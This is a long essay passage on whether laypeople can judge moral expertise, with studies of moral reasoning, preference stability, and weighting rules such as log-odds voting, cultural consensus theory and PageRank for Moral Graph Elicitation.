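In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert. McGrath compared moral judges with weather apps. Someone who knows no meteorology can find out which app is reliable by going outside to see if it is raining, just as people can judge a cobbler by wearing the shoes. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about many moral questions, and the only way to tell which of them is right seems to be to use one's own moral judgment. As Pierson and Gibert point out, bad judges will then choose other bad judges, because those are the people who agree with them. By contrast, someone with a terrible sense of direction can easily find out who has a good one.

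*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) describes a sceptical argument that McGrath made in a 2008 paper, based on the lack of an independent check on moral judgments. Many people deny that humans are warming the climate, but those who accept it can point to a consensus among identifiable experts. We can't do this for disputed moral questions, so McGrath thinks that we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than in ourselves, and that our beliefs about these questions are not knowledge. Studying ethics does not change this, because ethicists have not reached agreement. McGrath adds that the best moral training might be a childhood among virtuous people who spend little time examining arguments.

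Sherman thinks we should give the opinions of people we regard as equally good judges about as much weight as our own, but doubts that everyone is an equally good judge of morality. If everyone were, large majorities would nearly always be right. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but would then have to become confident that it is wrong, because a 2014 Gallup poll found that most Americans thought so. There would also be no reason to count only Americans' opinions. Worldwide opinion would probably count against same-sex marriage, and the opinions of past generations might even count in favor of slavery. If propaganda spread a moral view faster than argument did, propaganda would be the better guide to the truth.

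MGE counts every verdict the same, so in practice it treats its participants as equally good judges. If a developer defended this by saying that nobody can identify the better judges, that would be an equally good reason to include the rest of the world. Sherman also points out that a lack of proof that people differ in ability is not evidence that they are equal.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

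Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a novice could choose between two supposed experts who disagree. The novice might use the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of bias, and track records. Goldman mainly has science, medicine and the courts in mind. Most of this evidence is weaker for moral questions.

Novices often can't assess a scientist's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this some evidence of greater knowledge, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. In ethics, anyone can assess many of the premises, such as that suffering is bad. But a listener who does so is using their own moral judgment, and is therefore taking advice rather than deferring. A listener who judges only how well the experts debate avoids this, but doesn't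 learn which premises are true. Howell's Sam, for example, wrote dissertations for and against utilitarianism, and might answer every objection to both.

Lackey replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that we should treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. Even if a family can't tell which of two hospital ethics consultants is right more often, they can tell which one explains the issues clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Those qualities would be a good basis for choosing an ethicist to write notes for participants. They are less useful for deciding how much an ethicist's verdict should count, because that depends on how often the ethicist is right.

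Agreement among experts can be misleading if they are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses a probability calculation to show why the followers add nothing. If two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H, the odds that H is true increase by a factor of

If two people, X and Y, both believe a moral claim H, the strength of their agreement as evidence for H is given by the likelihood ratio P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false). The second factor measures how much Y's belief adds to X's. If Y is equally likely to share X's belief whether H is true or false, that factor equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

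Suppose an ethicist accepts 80% of true claims in some area and 40% of false ones. Her belief in a claim then doubles the odds that it is true. If a student copies 90% of her beliefs, the true and the false alike, the student's agreement adds no evidence, because the student is as likely to copy a false belief as a true one. An independent colleague with the same accuracy as the ethicist would double the odds again by agreeing. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

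A non-expert can count opinions without making moral judgments, but needs moral judgment to estimate the 80% and the 40%. If the ethicist accepted false claims more often than true ones, agreement from an equally bad, independent colleague would give us a second reason to doubt the claim.

Academic degrees and other appraisals by third parties raise the same question about the appraisers. As Goldman notes, a degree shows that its holder broadly agrees with the people who awarded it about the basic facts and methods of the field. In medicine, someone can eventually check those people's judgments against what happens to patients. In ethics, a doctorate is better evidence that someone knows the arguments about abortion than that they know whether abortion is wrong. It can therefore help identify Mintz-Woo's weak experts, who know what various positions imply, but not strong experts.

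### Signs of bias

Evidence of bias is more useful. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can become more wary of the companies' studies without knowing which drugs work. Similarly, people could discount a slave trader's opinion of slavery before deciding whether slavery was wrong, because they knew from other subjects that money distorts judgment.

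King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of McGrath's sceptical argument is poorly supported and probably false. In reply, McGrath concedes that abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge than opponents who had money in the slave trade. But McGrath doubts that any current moral dispute has one side that so clearly depends on bias, false information or bad arguments.

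In current disputes, it is often hard to distinguish bias from knowledge. A woman who has had an abortion has a reason to want to believe it was permissible, but she also knows things about the decision that most people don't. A father who raised three children on strict routines likewise has a reason to want to believe that routines work, but he also has experience with them. Before discounting either person's judgment, a developer would have to decide whether their interest in the answer distorts it more than their experience improves it, which would be hard without some view about abortion or strict routines.

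### Track records and changes of mind

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Today only astronomers can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who can't repair a car can tell that a mechanic has done so. The answers to moral questions rarely become this easy to check. For example, people will never be able to just look and see whether a parent was right to put curiosity ahead of discipline.

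McGrath suggests using past disagreements as a substitute. Someone who has often disagreed with another person, but has usually come to agree with them after further thought, has some reason to trust them about current disagreements. Enoch's narrator has this reason to trust Alon about wars. Peter may have had it too, because each time the women explained what they meant and he understood, he gained some evidence that they noticed more sexism than he did.

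The credentials problem therefore seems less serious for people who are partly competent and can recognize a good judgment that they would not have reached alone. A narrow question also helps. Jones and Schroeter (2012) argue in *Moral expertise* that moral expertise typically has several strands and covers only certain domains. Peter needs evidence only that the women are good at spotting sexism, not that they are right about morality in general.

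But people may adopt someone's view because that person is persuasive. A cult leader's followers have also changed their minds in the leader's favor many times. To treat that record as evidence that the leader is a better moral judge, they would need a reason to think their later views are better than their earlier ones, apart from now holding them.

Pierson and Gibert ask whether track records could work on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals, and John Stuart Mill about women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath accepts that this counts in favor of utilitarianism, though we would have to compare the records of Kantians and others. This method judges past thinkers by present moral views, which Bentham and Mill helped to form. Someone who regretted the changes they argued for would rate them lower.

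### What happens to people who follow the advice

Another proposal is to look at how advice affects the people who follow it. If someone acts on a neighbor's moral advice, nothing else important changes, and their life then goes noticeably better, that is some evidence that the advice was correct. If this happens to most people who consult the neighbor, the best explanation may be that the neighbor has moral knowledge. Noticing that someone's life has improved takes some moral judgment, but a person can have that much and still need an expert. McGrath similarly suggests that unrest is evidence of injustice in a society, and thinks that checking moral judges differs only in degree from checking forecasters.

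This proposal comes closest to checking the results directly. It suits a village where people know about each other's lives, but a company with many users could also try it. For example, the company could randomly assign parents to get advice based on either "Igniting Curiosity" or "Inspiring Discipline", then ask the families a year later how things were going. With thousands of families, other changes in their lives would roughly even out between the two groups.

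The results would be informative, but someone would have to decide what counts as going well. If one group of children were happier and the other were better at mathematics, the question of which mattered more would be much like the one participants in MGE had already answered. Also, following good moral advice can make a person worse off. An engineer who reports a dangerous fault may lose her job, so by this test the friend who told her to keep quiet could look like the wiser adviser. A fair check would have to include everyone the advice affects, and people who disagree about abortion also disagree about whether that includes the fetus.

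Sliwa thinks requiring an independent check is too demanding, because by that standard we could not assess the reliability of our own moral judgment either. This is a good reply to people who demand proof of everyone else's reliability but not their own, though it doesn't help a developer who has to choose among 500 strangers.

### Advantages that opponents would admit

Sherman argues that people sometimes have good reason to think they are better placed than their opponents to judge a particular issue, even without an independent check. His examples are same-sex marriage and the equality of men and women, both of which he supports. He considers saying that he has studied ethics, knows many gay people, or has heard moving sermons on the subject. But his opponents would deny that these things improve his judgment, and might say they have corrupted it.

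He therefore proposes three conditions for claiming an advantage. Most people who have an opinion about it should agree that it is an advantage. Those who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it. There should be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed.

Sherman thinks three advantages meet these conditions. The first is being willing to consider that one might be wrong, since people who refuse will not correct their mistakes. The second is not favoring a view just because it is traditional. Nearly everyone believes that people once resisted some moral improvement for too long, so nearly everyone should accept that this bias exists. The third is knowing about common errors such as confirmation bias, or being around people who do.

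Sherman doesn't need to show that most supporters of same-sex marriage have these advantages, only that most people who have them support it. He thinks this is likely but admits that he has no hard evidence, and that his main reason for thinking he has no equally serious defects is that he hasn't noticed any. Knowing about common errors seems the weakest of the three advantages, because expertise did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments.

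Sherman recommends treating such explanations as hypotheses to test. He sometimes wonders whether people oppose assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking about their own deaths. If so, people who have to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide, other things being equal. A developer could test similar explanations during elicitation. For example, a developer who suspects that participants prefer "Igniting Curiosity" because they underestimate how far a child might fall behind could give some of them the facts and see whether their verdicts change.

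### Choosing the weights

Suppose a developer wants to give ethicists' verdicts double weight. To justify that weight, the developer would need some idea of how often ethicists and other people are right about disputed questions, which requires knowing some of the answers. A panel could set the weights instead, but someone would have to choose the panel. Whoever sets the weights or chooses the panel must already have the ability the weights were meant to supply, which is to tell good moral judgments from bad ones. Without it, they will tend to favor people who agree with them.

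Test questions with agreed answers would not help a non-expert much. Almost everyone would say that torturing people for fun is wrong, so asking about it wouldn't separate good judges from average ones. Someone who is right about easy cases may also be unreliable about hard ones.

Ruling out bad judges is easier than ranking good ones. A developer can exclude participants who fail a factual question about the story they read, and its own employees, who have a financial interest in the answers. It can also check for inconsistency by showing participants a story and its reversed version. However, if most participants approve both versions, the problem is probably with the stories, and excluding these participants would leave very few judges and might exclude many ethicists too.

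How much this helps depends on the people who remain. Suppose ten of the 15 people judging an arrow are each right 60% of the time, independently, and the other five are guessing. The majority will be right about 70% of the time. If the developer replaces the five guessers with people like the other ten, this rises to 79%. But if a prejudice common in their society means that the ten are right only 40% of the time, the same replacement reduces the majority's accuracy from 30% to 21%. The developer could not tell these two situations apart with a test for guessing.

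Ruling out bad judges is therefore enough only if careful, informed and fairly consistent people tend to be right about the question. That is plausible for how to treat a child who won't do his homework, but less so for abortion, which such people have disagreed about for decades. The developer could still draw the moral graph several times, with and without the people whose judgment is in doubt, and put more trust in the arrows that appear every time. Those arrows could be wrong too, but not because the developer chose the wrong participants as judges.

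## What experiments show about lay judgments of moral quality

Psychologists can find out whether people agree about which reasoning is better, whose advice people rate highly, and whether people give the same answer a week later, but not how often people are right about disputed moral questions.

### Liking reasoning that one cannot restate

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. He cared less about their answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. At stage 1, people think about punishment, and may say that Heinz should not steal because he might go to prison. At stage 3, they ask what a good husband would do. At stage 4, they worry about what would happen to society if people broke the law whenever it suited them, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal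 to rights and principles that the law ought to serve. Kohlberg held that people move through the stages in this order and that their justifications improve at each stage.

MGE depends on people recognizing values they could not have written, and two early studies in Kohlberg's tradition tested a similar ability. James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg (1969), and later Rest alone (1973), asked people to rank statements typical of different stages of moral reasoning and to restate them in their own words. Writers on moral education soon simplified the results to the claim that people can understand reasoning one stage above their own and prefer the highest stage they can understand.

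Berkowitz, in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (1981), argues that neither half of the formula matches Rest's findings. Participants in the 1973 study typically preferred stage 6, the highest stage Rest showed them, rather than the stage just above their own. They mostly understood only the kinds of reasoning they already used. Among people who had used a substantial amount of reasoning above their main stage before the test, 84% understood statements above that stage, compared with only about 30% of the others.

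Many people apparently liked reasoning that they could not put into their own words. Perhaps they sensed that it was better, as a concertgoer can hear that a pianist is good without knowing how she does it, or perhaps the language impressed them. Berkowitz cites a 1979 study by Moran and Joniak that supports the second explanation. People preferred lower-stage statements to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage statements had more elaborate wording.

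### Sorting statements from simplistic to wise

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, studied a question unusually close to MGE's. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort three sets of nine statements from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action each statement supported. The researchers avoided the Dutch word for "moral" because students associate it with old-fashioned precepts. One set gave reasons for Heinz not to steal, another gave reasons for him to steal, and the third was about keeping a promise. The statements represented moral stages 1 to 5 and the four steps between them.

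This design controls for some obvious confounds. Every statement in a set supported the same action, so students could not rank the statements by which conclusion they liked. The statements in each set were similar in length, and the higher-stage ones were not significantly more complex.

The average correlation between a student's order and Kohlberg's was 0.59 and 0.53 in the two groups of Dutch students, 0.42 among Russian 16-year-olds and 0.34 among Russian 14-year-olds. With nine statements, a correlation of 0.59 means that students typically placed a statement a little over two places from its position in Kohlberg's theory, compared with between three and four places if they had sorted at random. No other order fitted the answers better overall. Individuals varied a great deal, though, and only two of the 749 students ranked the stages in the same order in all three sets.

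This is fairly good evidence that people with no special training share some sense of which moral reasoning is better. Other work in this tradition is less consistent. Boom and colleagues report that a ranking test in Rest's 1973 study of 47 people gave no clear positive result, which they attribute to the small sample. They also cite a 1984 study by Walker, de Vries and Bichard, in which people valued higher-stage statements more even after the researchers accounted for difficult language. *Stage structure in objective moral judgments* found that people's ratings of the importance of different reasons partly fit Kohlberg's order, but a later study of 234 people did not replicate this.

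The students in the sorting task agreed mainly about the bottom of the scale. They most often ranked the stage 1 statement lowest, but the Dutch students did not reliably rank stage 5 above stage 4, and the Russian students made no clear distinctions above stage 3. Boom and colleagues had predicted this, because they think people can see what is wrong with ways of thinking they have outgrown but can't consistently rank those they have not reached. In line with this, students who scored higher on a separate test of moral reasoning also matched Kohlberg's order more closely, with a correlation of 0.51.

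Most pairs in MGE probably resemble the top of the scale more than the bottom, because the chatbot has already turned each participant's slogan into a thoughtful list. "Inspiring Discipline" is not simplistic in the way that fear of prison is. The sorting task is therefore better evidence that people can reject crude values than that they can choose between two respectable ones. It is also weak evidence that people can rank values more sophisticated than their own.

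### Whether Kohlberg's order is the right one

Sorting statements in Kohlberg's order shows good judgment only if that order is correct. Putting individual rights above social order, and both above loyalty to family and friends, is a substantive moral position that many people reject. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card might rank an appeal to God's law above an appeal to rights. She would probably be rated lower under Kohlberg's theory for this, though someone who shared her faith would not think her judgment was worse.

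*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, which defends a revised version of the theory, lists several long-standing objections, including that it is sexist and culturally biased, and that it presents a political ideology as cognitive development. The psychologist Nicholas Emler and colleagues make the political objection, arguing that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is really one between conservatives and liberals. Boom and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule this out for the higher stages, but reply that it would not easily explain why students' sorting of the statements differed by age and by score on the test of moral reasoning. However, the older students were all Dutch and the younger ones all Russian, which weakens this reply because age is hard to separate from education and country.

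MGE avoids this objection by taking its order from the participants instead of a psychologist's manual. But the researchers then have no outside standard, even a disputed one, to compare that order with.

### Rating a chatbot against an ethicist

In more recent studies, people rate moral advice directly. Dillion and colleagues (2025) had laypeople compare a language model's advice with a newspaper ethicist's. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), the result shows that a model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning, under favorable conditions, was rated at or above the human level.

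These ratings show how good the advice seemed to people. If laypeople can tell good moral advice from bad, the model's advice was probably about as good as the ethicist's. Otherwise, the ratings may mostly reflect tone, length, or how far the advice agreed with what the raters already thought. Citing the ratings as proof that the model gives good advice assumes that laypeople are good judges, which the ratings can't establish because they come from the people whose judgment is in question.

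In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied what attracts people to a moral adviser. They measured the values of 121 adults in the United States and Britain with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. Three chatbots answered each dilemma. If a participant cared more about friends than about achievement, one chatbot told her to go to the party for her friend's sake. Another told her to go because it would help her career. The third told her to stay home and prepare, and gave the importance of friendship as the reason.

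When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the chatbot that shared both their values and their decision, and 10 points more often than the one that shared only their decision.

Choosing an adviser who shares your values but disagrees with you may be sensible, since they might notice something you missed. But the same reply counted as sharing one participant's values and not another's, so a preference for it reflects the participant's own values as well as the reply. Park and colleagues also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so the "opposite" decision may sometimes have been the one the participant would have made.

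Participants were also more willing to ask a chatbot for advice than to trust it to act for them. When they imagined using the same chatbots for new tasks, 12% wanted none of them for consultation, compared with 38% for acting on their behalf.

A similar preference could affect MGE, because the software shows participants stories about values close to their own. Someone whose card resembles "Igniting Curiosity" may approve of the astronomy story partly because the narrator ends up agreeing with them. Klingefjord and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether participants say yes more often when the later value in a story is closer to their own card than the earlier value is.

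Researchers can compare what moral advice contains instead of asking people how good it seems. Zhu and Lazar had language models write scoring criteria for 100 of the dilemmas in MoReBench, the benchmark with criteria written by people trained in moral philosophy. According to an automated judge, three leading models' criteria covered between 84% and 89% of the content of the human ones. This comparison is more informative than a rating because anyone can check whether a consideration is on a list. But listing considerations turns out to be easy, even for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86%, slightly more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended moral analyses scored 54% against Gemini's 72%. Deciding which consideration matters most in a case is probably harder, and it is closer to what participants do in MGE.

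### Asking the same question again

If a moral question has a right answer, a person who answers it differently on different days must be wrong at least once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks and varied only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they took longer or found the decision harder.

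Those studies had fewer than 50 participants each. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they used to drink. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. These rates may be higher among the public, because the analysis left out people who failed attention checks or dropped out early.

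Wiser-than verdicts may be more or less stable than choices about kidneys, but instability of this size would matter for only some arrows. Suppose 15 people judge an arrow, and each gives their less usual answer 20% of the time. A majority will say yes more than 99% of the time if all 15 lean towards yes, but only 73% of the time if nine lean towards yes and six towards no. In the second case, repeating the vote with the same people could easily remove the arrow. The developer could find these fragile arrows by asking some participants again a week later.

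### Learning or error

Someone who thinks about kidneys for two weeks might change their answer because they learned something, rather than by mistake. Keswani and colleagues therefore tried to work out why their participants changed their answers.

A simple statistical model, fitted for each person and session, estimated how much each feature of the patients affected the choices. The people with the most consistent answers relied on relatively few features from the start, and on fewer as the sessions went on. Among people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the estimated effects changed considerably from one session to the next. AI models also predicted this group's choices less well, and one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group.

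People may have relied on fewer features because they were learning what mattered to them, or because they were tired and looking only at years of life gained is less work than comparing eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The same ambiguity affects MGE. A story in which someone stops worrying about five things and concentrates on one could describe a person who has come to see what was always important, or a person who is tired. Participants can't tell which from the order of the values. They have to judge from the story's explanation, so the reliability of their judgments depends heavily on how easily a convincing explanation can mislead them.

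### What a convincing text can do

People's moral judgments can change with the order in which they see trolley cases, and in response to unexplained advice from ChatGPT. Research on other uses of AI suggests that adding reasons does not necessarily protect people from being swayed by bad advice. According to studies that Park and colleagues cite, explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it is correct, and people may examine a system's reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Suggestions from an AI writing assistant can also influence the opinions people express.

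Replacing the participants with a language model would not obviously help. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

These experiments make it plausible that GPT-4's stories influence participants' judgments about which values are wiser in Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), but they don't show by how much. Reading about a stranger whose outlook has changed is different from receiving advice about a trolley problem, and MGE participants can answer that the stranger did not become wiser. To measure the influence, a developer would need to vary the stories.

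### Running the story in both directions

Researchers could randomly assign each participant to either the astronomy story or the reversed one about piano practice, with the same two values cards and the same context. No participant should judge both stories, because they might notice the contradiction and adjust their answers to look consistent.

If 80% of one group approve the move to curiosity and 70% of the other approve the move to discipline, many people would probably approve both. The groups should be alike because chance determined who read which story, so at least 80% + 70% − 100% = 50% of people would approve whichever move they read about. People who would approve only the move to curiosity outnumber those who would approve only the move to discipline by 10 percentage points, which is a much weaker endorsement of curiosity than 80% suggests. If the second figure were 15% instead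 of 70%, possibly nobody would approve both.

The trial's maximum of 15 verdicts per arrow would be far too few for this comparison. With 15 people reading each story, the difference between the two percentages would have a margin of error of about 35 points. With 100 people, it would be about 14 points. A second trial with 500 participants reading three stories each could therefore test about seven arrows, enough to show whether the problem was common.

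The hardest part is making the two stories equally good. Swapping the cards in GPT-4's prompts would produce a reversed story, but the model might write more warmly about curiosity than about discipline. Park and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with their chatbots' replies, which had to argue for either decision from either value. They had 42 people identify each reply's recommendation and underlying value without knowing what the researchers intended. They also required that accuracy differ by no more than 5 percentage points between people who shared the value and people who didn't. Researchers testing MGE could use a similar check and ask a parent who believes in routines to write the story in favor of discipline. On Taylor's view, if even the value's supporters could not write a convincing story, that would be evidence that the change was not a gain.

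Having another group compare the two cards without a story would also help, as would including a few changes that almost nobody would defend. For example, a father might stop asking what his son finds difficult and start worrying about what the neighbors think of the boy's grades. The sorting experiments suggest that people would reject this story however well GPT-4 wrote it. If they approved it, the problem would be much more serious than a few doubtful arrows.

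Majorities in favor of both directions would mean that the verdicts depended on the stories as well as the values. The participants might still be judging well. A person who never finishes anything may need discipline, while a person exhausted by routines may need curiosity, so both narrators could have become wiser. But an arrow that ignores this difference would give the chatbot bad guidance. The developer could remove it, or replace "When motivation is an issue" with two narrower contexts and ask participants again.

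If participants approved only the move to curiosity, the developer could be more confident that the verdict did not come from the story alone. Participants might still share a bias toward curiosity, just as the students who sorted Kohlberg's statements might have shared his politics. The test is therefore more useful for finding bad arrows than for proving that the others are right.

Klingefjord and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from their experiment that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom, and they hope that people will one day be able to check values proposed by a superintelligent AI. Passing the test once with GPT-4 would not be enough for that purpose, because a more capable model could presumably write a more convincing story that either value is wiser. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new model that wrote the stories.

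## How weighting rules decide whose verdict counts more

After discarding the doubtful stories, a developer still has to combine the verdicts on the rest. One option is to count every verdict equally. Giving better judges more influence requires a weighting rule, which is any method that makes some judges or verdicts count more than others in the result. Choosing the weights by hand raises the credentials problem, but some rules need no list of experts, and MGE uses one of these to pick its winning values.

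### Weights from known accuracy

The usual starting point is a model that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. A group chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Members vote independently, and each has the same chance of being right. In a group of 101, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each member is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each member is right 40% of the time.

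In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush consider groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. The best rule for independent judges is a weighted vote. A judge who is right with probability p gets the weight

log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula comes from multiplying odds. Suppose there is no prior reason to favor either answer. If a judge who is right 90% of the time says yes, the odds are 9 to 1 that yes is correct. If a judge who is right 60% of the time says no, that multiplies the odds of no by 1.5. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the weights can be added like votes. One 90% judge outvotes five 60% judges, because 9 is more than 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Six 60% judges would outvote the 90% judge, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

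The same arithmetic shows when weighting is worthwhile. If the head of marketing is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, the firm should do what the head of marketing says, because it will then be right 80% of the time, compared with 74% if all three have equal votes. If the other two are right 70% of the time, an equal vote is best. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls these two extremes the elitist expert rule and the democratic simple majority rule, and describes intermediate rules between them.

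The rule fails if the estimates of accuracy are wrong. If the judge at 0.9 is really at 0.7, she should outvote two judges at 0.6 but not three. Such a mistake can do little harm. Suppose a developer always follows an ethicist over four other participants who are each right 60% of the time. If she is right 90% of the time, an equal vote among all five would be less accurate, at 79%. If she is right 70% of the time, an equal vote would be slightly more accurate, at 72%. But if she does no better than a coin toss on disputed questions, following her gives 50% accuracy when an equal vote would give 65%. If she is right less than half the time, her weight should be negative, so that her yes counts as a no. *Algorithmic calculation of the optimality probability of decision rules* studies committees where only the ranking of members by accuracy is known, but a developer would still need to know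 who ranks above whom.

In *The significance of independent decisions*, Nitzan and Paroush list the rule's other conditions, which are that the judges want the same thing, vote independently, and face two symmetric alternatives. MGE may not fully meet any of the three, because participants may want different things from a chatbot, everyone judging an arrow reads the same story, and the story argues for one side.

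A rejection can be stronger evidence than an approval. Suppose again that participants approve 80% of good changes and 70% of bad ones. An approval then multiplies the odds that the change is good by 8/7, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is bad by 30/20, or 1.5. Since (8/7)³ is about 1.49, one rejection slightly outweighs three approvals. A developer who believed these figures should require more than three-quarters of participants to approve, instead of a bare majority, whoever the participants were.

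### Weights from agreement

Anthropologists often don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from how often people agree, an approach called cultural consensus theory. Tennis players, for example, should agree with each other about tennis more than people who have never played, because the players' answers reflect the same facts.

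The model says that an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called cultural competence, and otherwise guesses. Half of all guesses on yes-or-no questions are right, so someone with a D of 0.8 is right 90% of the time. Two informants who answer independently will give the same answer with probability

(1 + D₁D₂) / 2.

An anthropologist can estimate each person's competence without an answer key by counting how often each pair agrees. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her competence, 0.64. Her competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.6 and Cara's 0.4. This means they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the log-odds formula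 converts these accuracies into weights. Ben and Cara together just outvote Ann, because their combined odds are 9.3 to her 9.

With more people, the equations rarely fit exactly, so Romney and colleagues use a form of factor analysis to find the closest solution. They tested it on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The method's estimates of competence correlated 0.93 with estimates from the students' actual scores, and it recovered the right answer to every question but one. It got that one wrong because most students believed, incorrectly, that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Even with only four students, two of them weak, it got 37 of the 40 right.

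The Spartacus question points to a larger problem, which is that rates of agreement can't show whether judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions, and so do two judges who are each right 30% of the time. Ann, Ben and Cara's rates of agreement would be the same if they were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Romney and colleagues rule this out by assuming that competence is never negative. That is reasonable for tennis, but if most people in a society share a prejudice, the rule will give the most weight to whoever judges by it most consistently.

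What counts as a correct answer also matters. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, says the method estimates the "culturally appropriate or correct" answers. Romney and colleagues applied it to 24 people in Guatemala who had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and noncontagious. Seventeen of the 24 people classed polio as noncontagious. An anthropologist recording local beliefs would want to know this, but a doctor should not treat polio patients as if they weren't contagious. Most developers using moral verdicts are presumably in the doctor's position, since they want to know what is wiser and not just what Americans think is wiser.

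The method includes a test that lets a developer check whether the rule applies. If everyone draws on the same body of knowledge, one factor should explain most of the pattern of agreement. A single factor did when informants said which diseases were contagious, but not when they said which needed hot or cold remedies, a distinction many writers had assumed was a shared belief in Latin America. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent common view about these remedies. Verdicts about abortion might well fail the same test.

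A minority with better judgment is harder to handle. Suppose three of the ten people in Peter's cooperative house noticed subtle sexism that the other seven missed. Their verdicts would match their housemates' less often, so the rule would rate them as less competent. A researcher might see that the three agreed closely with each other, but could not tell from this whether they were experts or a clique.

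MGE would also need different data. Participants judged only three stories each, so most pairs of participants would have had few or no stories in common. Romney and colleagues' table of how many informants a study needs starts at an average competence of 0.5, which means being right 75% of the time. Judges who are right 60% of the time have a competence of only 0.2, so the table doesn't cover them.

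### PageRank and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues avoid the need to estimate anyone's accuracy by ranking values instead of judges. They do this with PageRank, which Google's founders designed. A web page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. In the moral graph, a value ranks highly if participants judged it wiser than other highly ranked values. The standard formula is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/out(u).

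Here N is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. The damping factor d, between 0 and 1, controls how much of a value's score passes along its arrows. A common choice is 0.85, though Klingefjord and colleagues do not report theirs. Each score depends on others, so a computer can start with equal scores and recalculate them until they stop changing.

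Suppose participants judged A wiser than each of B, C and E, and judged D wiser than A. There are no other arrows.

B → A, C → A, E → A, A → D

A value with no incoming arrows scores 1, so B, C and E score 1 each. A scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. D therefore outranks A, even though D has one incoming arrow and A has three. If the developer counted arrows instead, A would rank first.

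Klingefjord and colleagues call this a transitive vote, since people who judged A wiser than B indirectly support D. They compare it to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the chain of recommendations. The procedure does not label any judge an expert, but some verdicts count for more than others. The arrow from A to D adds 3.02 to D's score, while each arrow to A adds 0.85. This difference in weight is how "Informed Autonomy" could rise to the top under PageRank while slipping slightly under direct votes.

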